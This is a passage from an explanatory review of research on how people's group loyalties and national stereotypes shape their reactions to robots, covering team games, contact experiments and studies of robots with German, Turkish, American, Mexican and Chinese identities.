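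De Jong and colleagues found that the bias was stronger among people who identified with their team, meaning that they valued it, liked it and felt connected to it. This was true in both the human and the robot games, and mostly in how people rated the other team. The finding fits social identity theory, but the researchers measured identification and did not vary it, and people who care about their team probably also care more about winning. Adding identification to the statistical model improved its fit in the all-human game but not consistently in the games with robots.

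### When membership matters

Hoorn (2018) suggests in *Theory of Robot Communication* that the experiments that find group effects are those that make membership obvious and relevant to a task involving competition, survival or aggression. As a contrast, Hoorn cites a 2013 experiment by Rau, Li and Liu in which people worked with a robot on a problem about survival at sea. The robot supposedly came from either the participant's own university or another one, which was irrelevant to the task and had no significant effect.

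The noise experiment and the reaction game fit this account well, because armbands or team logos marked the sides and the sides determined who won. Other results fit less well. Armin's nationality was irrelevant to whether the students liked the robot's design, and Kuchenbrandt and colleagues reported a preference for NAO after an arbitrary grouping. Psyc Bot is the closest comparison, because its link to the students' university was much like the one that had no effect in 2013. In the Psyc Bot study, 15 of 18 students chose the home robot, but both robots were in front of them with banners naming their universities, which made the contrast obvious. This result therefore supports the argument about obviousness more than the one about relevance.

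A recent experiment suggests that relevance is not enough either. In the 1990s, Nass, Fogg and Moon found that people who depended on a computer came to see it as a teammate. In *“Superhuman” Robots in Teams* (2025), researchers at the University of Amsterdam tested whether this holds for an advanced social robot. They varied whether each of 260 participants depended on the robot and whether it displayed mental abilities beyond a human's.

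Whether people depended on the robot did not affect how much they conformed to it or how much they saw themselves and the robot as a single group. People did conform more when the robot displayed superior abilities. If participants were split evenly between conditions, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, so it would very probably have found a moderate effect. It was far more sensitive than the experiments of 2011 to 2014.

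The result for conformity matches that of the shell game. In both cases people seem to have considered whether the robot was likely to be right, and paid little attention to whose team it was on. It is harder to explain why they did not feel that they and the robot were a group, as sharing a task is about as relevant as a connection can be. According to *How human are our machines?* (2025), the doctoral dissertation that includes the experiment, people no longer respond to machines as they did when Nass did this research, because both the machines and people's experience of them have changed. In another experiment in the dissertation, people did not return the help a robot had given them.

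But the Amsterdam researchers varied whether people needed the robot, not which side it was on. The largest effects in this literature come from games with a rival team, where helping one side hurts the other. Hoorn's argument therefore explains how large group effects are better than it explains whether they occur.

Hoorn also suggests that people who forget about a robot's programmers and treat the robot itself as the speaker do not see it as belonging to any social group. The team experiments are evidence against this as a general claim, because the robots in them belonged to a team regardless of who had built them. The suggestion is more plausible when a robot's group membership depends on its origin. Armin, MAIK and Psyc Bot were all in-group robots largely because of who had supposedly developed or programmed them, and a person who stopped thinking about those people might well stop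 caring where the robot came from.

### Robots as an out-group to humans

So far, "out-group robot" has meant a robot on another team or from another country or university. But every robot is also a machine among humans, and in that sense belongs to an out-group. People's reactions to robots resemble reactions to human out-groups in some ways. Some people fear that robots will take their jobs, as others fear that immigrants will, and some feel anxious around robots or avoid them.

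Social psychologists have pointed out that making robots more humanlike could make them either more or less welcome. People may feel more empathy for humanlike robots and treat them more like members of their own group. But such robots also threaten the idea that humans are distinctive, and people may suspect that the robots' human qualities are a deception.

The team experiments show some evidence of the first tendency and little of the second. Fraune's participants treated NAO more like a human player than they treated the beeping disc. de Jong and colleagues found no consistent difference between Cozmo and NAO overall. In an analysis the researchers describe as exploratory, however, the team bias was weaker toward Cozmo and stronger toward NAO among participants who believed they were really playing against robots. Neither experiment tests the threat to human distinctiveness well, because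 NAO is a plastic robot about knee height that nobody would mistake for a person.

One kind of group membership can also make the other less noticeable. A German who thinks of Arman mainly as a machine may hardly notice that the robot is Turkish. There is some evidence of this effect among people, who feel more in common with human out-groups when they are thinking about robots.

### Making friends with a robot

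If robots are an out-group, contact might improve attitudes toward them, as Allport claimed it does between groups of people. Psychologists at Sabancı University in Istanbul tested this in two experiments published in 2026. They adapted a "fast friendship" exercise, in which two people take turns asking each other increasingly personal questions. Each participant's partner was Pepper, a humanoid robot called Doğa in the experiments, and each asked the other five questions. A hidden experimenter operated the robot, which gave prepared answers.

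In the first experiment, with 103 students, the 52 who talked with Doğa reported warmer attitudes toward social robots than the 51 who never saw it. Simply seeing a robot could have caused this difference, so the second experiment, with 148 people from the wider community, added a group who sat in the same room as the robot without interacting with it. Those who talked with Doğa trusted robots more than both other groups did, and this trust was associated with more sympathy and warmer attitudes.

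The researchers concluded that the conversation improved attitudes by building trust. But they asked about trust after attitudes in the same survey, so people who had come to like robots may have reported more trust as a result. The researchers also found signs of warmer attitudes toward some human out-groups, such as refugees, but in the second experiment these effects were only indirect, through sympathy for robots.

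This result is more encouraging than that of the card game study, where having MALIK as a partner did not detectably improve people's ratings of the robot. The contact in Istanbul was much more personal than a card game. The Istanbul researchers could also compare people who had met the robot with people who had not, which was not possible in the card game study.

The two studies also concerned different out-groups. The card game was about a robot with a foreign identity, and the Istanbul experiments were about robots as a category. Doğa is a typical Turkish name, so the robot in Istanbul was, at least by name, a compatriot of the people who talked with it. The Istanbul experiments suggest that personal contact can make robots in general more welcome, but they do not test whether it would help a robot that people also see as foreign.

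## National origin tested again, 2019 to 2026

The students who preferred Armin to Arman in 2012 could have had several reasons. They may have shown in-group bias, favouring the German robot because they were German. They may have relied on stereotypes about Germans and Turks, or about German and Turkish machines, which people of any nationality can hold. Or they may have judged the robot by their opinion of its developers. Later researchers tried robots from other countries, but most also recruited participants of only one nationality, which makes these reasons hard to separate.

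### What Turkish participants would add

Suppose German and Turkish participants rate a German robot and a Turkish robot on a scale from 1 to 7. Every robot starts with 4 points. It gains *g* points if it shares the participant's nationality, and *r* points if it is German, because everyone in the example thinks highly of German machines. The table shows the ratings if only group membership matters (*g* = 1), if only reputation matters (*r* = 1), or if each adds half a point.

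| What drives the ratings | Germans rate German robot | Germans rate Turkish robot | Turks rate German robot | Turks rate Turkish robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group bias | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Product reputation | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Both equally | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The German participants give the same ratings in every row. They prefer the German robot by *r* + *g*, which is always one point, so a study of Germans alone can measure only the sum. Turkish participants prefer the German robot by *r* − *g*. A researcher who tests both groups can average the two preferences to get *r* and halve their difference to get *g*.

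This arithmetic assumes that both groups favour their own robot equally, which may not be true. *Stereotypical nationality representations in HRI* (2023) describes research in which Dutch and Polish students both tended to attribute positive traits to the Dutch and negative ones to Poles, a pattern similar to the table's reputation row. It also notes that people may judge a robot from their own group better or worse, depending on how they see that group's competence and standing. If Turkish students preferred Armin, they could still feel some loyalty to Arman, outweighed by their opinion of German technology.

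The study closest to this crossed experiment used voices rather than robots. *The Role of Name, Origin, and Voice Accent in a Robot’s Ethnic Identity* (Barfield, 2024) describes research by Clifford Nass and Scott Brave in which first-generation Korean Americans rated a Korean-accented voice agent above an Australian-accented one, while white Americans preferred the Australian accent. Because the two groups preferred different accents, a reputation that each accent had with everyone cannot explain the results. But the white Americans were not Australian, so they were favouring a culture close to their own rather than their own group. Either group may also have found the more familiar accent easier to follow.

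Häring and colleagues, who ran the card game with MAIK and MALIK, answered the objection about reputation differently, arguing that arbitrary groups produce a similar bias. In the terms of the example, the minimal group experiment suggests that *g* can be above zero when *r* is zero, but it doesn't show how large either is for Germans and Turks.

Researchers could also use German participants alone to help separate in-group bias from admiration for German engineering, by asking how much being German matters to them. In-group bias should be stronger in people who identify strongly with the group, as de Jong and colleagues found with teams, while people indifferent to their nationality can still admire German engineering. The test would be imperfect because people proud of being German may also be proud of German products.

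### Robots from four foreign countries

If stereotypes affect judgments of robots independently of group loyalty, people should also judge robots from different foreign countries differently. Nicolas Spatola and colleagues tested this in *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception* (2019) with 139 French participants, most of them young women. Each participant rated pictures of four robots: a headless industrial machine, a mechanical-looking humanoid, a humanoid with a stylized face, and a robot that closely resembled a person.

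The researchers told each participant that all four robots came from the same country, either Canada, Spain, Russia or Turkey. They chose these countries based on a pretest, in which people saw Canada as warm and competent, Spain as warm but less competent, Russia as competent but cold, and Turkey as low on both.

Participants rated the mechanical humanoid as warmer when it came from Canada or Spain than when it came from Russia or Turkey. The published statistics imply a large difference, about 0.76 standard deviations. The difference was about 0.36 for the robot with the stylized face and not significant for the other two. Participants also attributed more "human nature" to the mechanical humanoid when it came from Canada or Spain. Haslam uses this term for emotional and individual qualities, which he contrasts with those of machines.

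None of the robots was French, so in-group bias cannot explain these differences. A stereotype about a foreign country was apparently enough to make a robot seem warmer or colder, and even more or less human. German students could likewise have rated Arman as colder because they thought of Turks as cold. But they would also have had to see Germans as warmer, and people's image of their own nation may reflect considerable in-group bias. Stereotypes and in-group bias are therefore harder to separate for warmth than for engineering.

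The experiment was less informative about competence. Participants in the main study did not see Canada and Russia as significantly more competent than Spain and Turkey, although the pretest had shown this difference. Spatola and colleagues still report that the mechanical humanoid seemed more "uniquely human" when it came from a competent country. They give a p-value of .048 for the interaction behind this claim, but their reported F of 2.17, with 3 and 133 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about .09.

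They also found that participants who thought a country was more competent rated its robots as more competent, and likewise for warmth. Both relationships were weak and could arise without any stereotype, because some people give high ratings to everything. The comparison between warm and cold countries does not have this problem, because the researchers decided which country each participant read about.

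Spatola and colleagues argue that their results are not just the country-of-origin effect that marketing researchers find with ordinary products. One of their reasons is that participants knew too little to judge the countries' technology. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their knowledge of the assigned country's technology at about 17 on average and of its robotics at about 5. This reason is not very convincing, since a person who knows nothing about Canadian robots can still have a hunch that they are good, and may rely on it more because of that lack of knowledge.

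They argue more convincingly that a product's reputation usually concerns qualities such as safety and robustness, not warmth. The results for the industrial robot support this. It was the most like an ordinary product, so a manufacturing reputation should have affected how participants judged it at least as much as the other robots, but they never judged it differently by country.

Spatola and colleagues suggest that a robot must look somewhat human before people apply national stereotypes to it. The results for the industrial robot fit this, but the effect did not simply grow with human likeness. Participants attributed fewer uniquely human traits to the most humanlike robot when it came from a country stereotyped as warm. The researchers suggest that people expected such a country to produce a pleasant robot and reacted against one they found unsettling. They had not predicted this result,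 so their explanation still needs to be tested separately.

The participants saw only pictures, and the researchers had them rate the country's own warmth and competence to bring the stereotype to mind. An ordinary "made in" label has no such reminder, and talking to a robot gives people much more information about it. *Stereotypical nationality representations in HRI* compares judgments made online with those made after interacting with a robot. In an online survey of 80 people, a virtual robot's accent influenced how competent and likeable it seemed, as earlier studies had found with people. When 74 people interacted with a physical robot that represented one of four nationalities, these preconceptions disappeared or mattered less than the general quality of the interaction, although stereotypes still had some influence.

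This makes it doubtful that ratings of pictures predict how people will feel about a robot they have met. But with 74 people divided among four versions, a comparison of any two had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, about 0.95 standard deviations. The study could have missed moderate effects of nationality that remained after the interaction.

### American, Mexican and Chinese robots

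Unlike the French study, experiments in the United States have included a robot from the participants' own country. Barfield showed 48 Americans videos of Misty II, a small robot with animated eyes. It introduced itself as Sarah or Bill from the United States, Maria or Jose from Mexico, or Fang or Muchen from China, and spoke English with a matching accent. Every participant saw all six versions. The table shows how often participants correctly identified or recalled each cue.

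| Version | Ethnic identity | Country of origin | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| Chinese | 87.5% | 97% | 80% |
| Mexican | 84% | 81% | 86% |

So people usually noticed a robot's nationality after a few words of introduction, as they must for nationality to bias them. Barfield tentatively concludes that the country of origin was an especially strong cue, but the experiment cannot establish this because name, accent and origin always matched. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt's experiment had the same limitation.

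Overall accuracy was high, but participants who had just heard the robot say that it was built in Mexico gave the wrong country almost a fifth of the time, and tended to choose the United States. Barfield suggests that they saw the two cultures as similar, or were used to Americans who speak English with a foreign accent. Barfield goes too far in also describing the errors as a bias toward the foreign robots, because someone can wrongly assume that any English-speaking robot is American without liking it less.

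Other American studies measured evaluations more directly. Barfield (2024) reports in a doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Machines and Algorithms*, that participants anthropomorphized a robot with American cues more than one with Chinese or Mexican cues. This result is the closest parallel to Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt's main finding, though it comes from a different country and involves different out-groups.

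*Evaluating Biases for Robots Presenting with Perceived National Identities* (2026) reports two further experiments with American participants. One compared robots that presented themselves as American and Mexican, and the other compared robots that presented themselves as American and Chinese. Participants showed a pronounced bias in favour of the American robot, but the results for the Mexican and Chinese identities were mixed. Participants may have consistently preferred the American robot without consistently thinking badly of the others. That would be closer to favouring insiders than to derogating outsiders, two effects that the comparison of Armin with Arman could not separate.

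These results are consistent with in-group bias, but the participants were again all from the favoured robot's country. Mexican participants might prefer the American robot too. The comparison with China is somewhat more informative because China is a leading producer of robots, so Americans have less reason to expect a Chinese robot to be technically inferior. But they may distrust Chinese products for other reasons, such as politics or privacy. Testing Chinese participants would help most, because if they preferred the Chinese robot while Americans preferred the American one, a reputation that both groups shared could not explain the difference.

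### Robots without a stated nationality

In these experiments, researchers gave each robot a nationality before asking participants to judge it. People who come across a robot in a shop or hospital may not know where it was made, and its appearance may not suggest a country. In *From "Made In" to Mukokuseki*, Seaborn, Kotani and Pennefather (2024) tested whether people see nationality in robots when nobody mentions it.

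"Mukokuseki" is a Japanese word meaning roughly "without nationality". The media scholar Koichi Iwabuchi used it to help explain the international success of Japanese consumer goods and characters whose design gives no obvious sign of where they come from. Such a design could work because people see no nationality in it, or because people in different countries each accept it as their own.

The researchers showed 110 Americans and 92 Japanese people photographs of nine robots. Eight came from either the United States or Japan, and the ninth, Pepper, was developed jointly by French and Japanese companies. They predicted that people would be more likely to see a nationality in humanlike robots, and would often identify the robots' country of origin. They also predicted that people who found a robot similar to themselves would assign it their own nationality.

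The results varied across robots, individuals and the two countries. People could sometimes tell where a robot came from, but other robots seemed stateless, in two different ways. How humanlike a robot looked and how similar people felt to it appeared to play key roles. Studies of race also often disagree about whether people see robots as having a race at all, according to Scientific American.

In the 2012 experiment, students felt closer to Armin. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt varied the robot's nationality, so the description must have caused that closeness. Outside the laboratory, people could also assume that a robot is a compatriot because it already seems similar to them. Some of the Americans who placed the Mexican Misty in the United States may have done this. If people often treat an unlabelled robot as one of their own, a local brand name may add less than Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt expected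 when they recommended one for each market.

### The people behind the robot

A robot's nationality can also suggest whose it is. Armin and MAIK both supposedly had German makers, and participants may have favoured them for that reason alone.

Researchers can use ownership to study this, because they can change a robot's owner without changing its name, appearance or country of manufacture. In *A Robot Among People*, Pham, Weisswange and colleagues (2026) describe such an experiment with a small robot that was attached to a whiteboard and did not look human. It followed a group's discussion by turning its gaze, nodding and shaking its head. The robot belonged to the participant, a group member who was speaking, the whole group, or someone outside the group.

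The robot behaved identically each time, but people interpreted it differently depending on who owned it. They could take it for an ally, an outsider, something the group shared or spoke through, or a mild disturbance. Ownership also affected whose views people thought the robot supported, and whether they saw its gestures as participation or as an attempt to influence the discussion. Pham and colleagues conclude that a robot's social meaning comes from how a group positions it, rather than from the robot itself. They do not report how common or strong these interpretations were.

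This gives some support to the idea that people see a robot as an extension of the people who own or make it. A nod from the speaker's own robot may look like the speaker's opinion. But the owners in the experiment were often in the room and had a stake in the discussion. Armin's developers were strangers whom the students would never meet, so their influence was probably weaker.

The two-by-two design would not distinguish this explanation from in-group bias toward the robots, because the ratings would look the same if German participants favoured German developers and Turkish participants favoured Turkish ones. Researchers would need to separate the robot's identity from that of its makers, for example by comparing a robot called Armin from a Turkish university with one called Arman from a German university. They could also vary the owner, since a German student may see a Turkish-made robot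 that belongs to their grandmother more as a family member than as a foreigner.

With people, these distinctions matter less. A Turkish engineer trained at a German university is still Turkish, and nobody owns the engineer. The engineer may also feel loyal to Turkey, to Germany or to both, and other people can take that into account. Social identity theory applies quite directly to a person who judges a robot, because that person belongs to groups and may care about them. How the theory applies to the robot is less clear, because the robot's membership depends entirely on what others say about it and which facts they consider relevant.

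Sophia, a humanoid robot designed in Hong Kong, shows how those facts can conflict. Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship, and Spatola and colleagues ask whether this changed how people saw it or whether its Hong Kong origin limited the effect. A Saudi could regard Sophia as a fellow citizen, a foreign product or a machine, and might judge it differently in each case.
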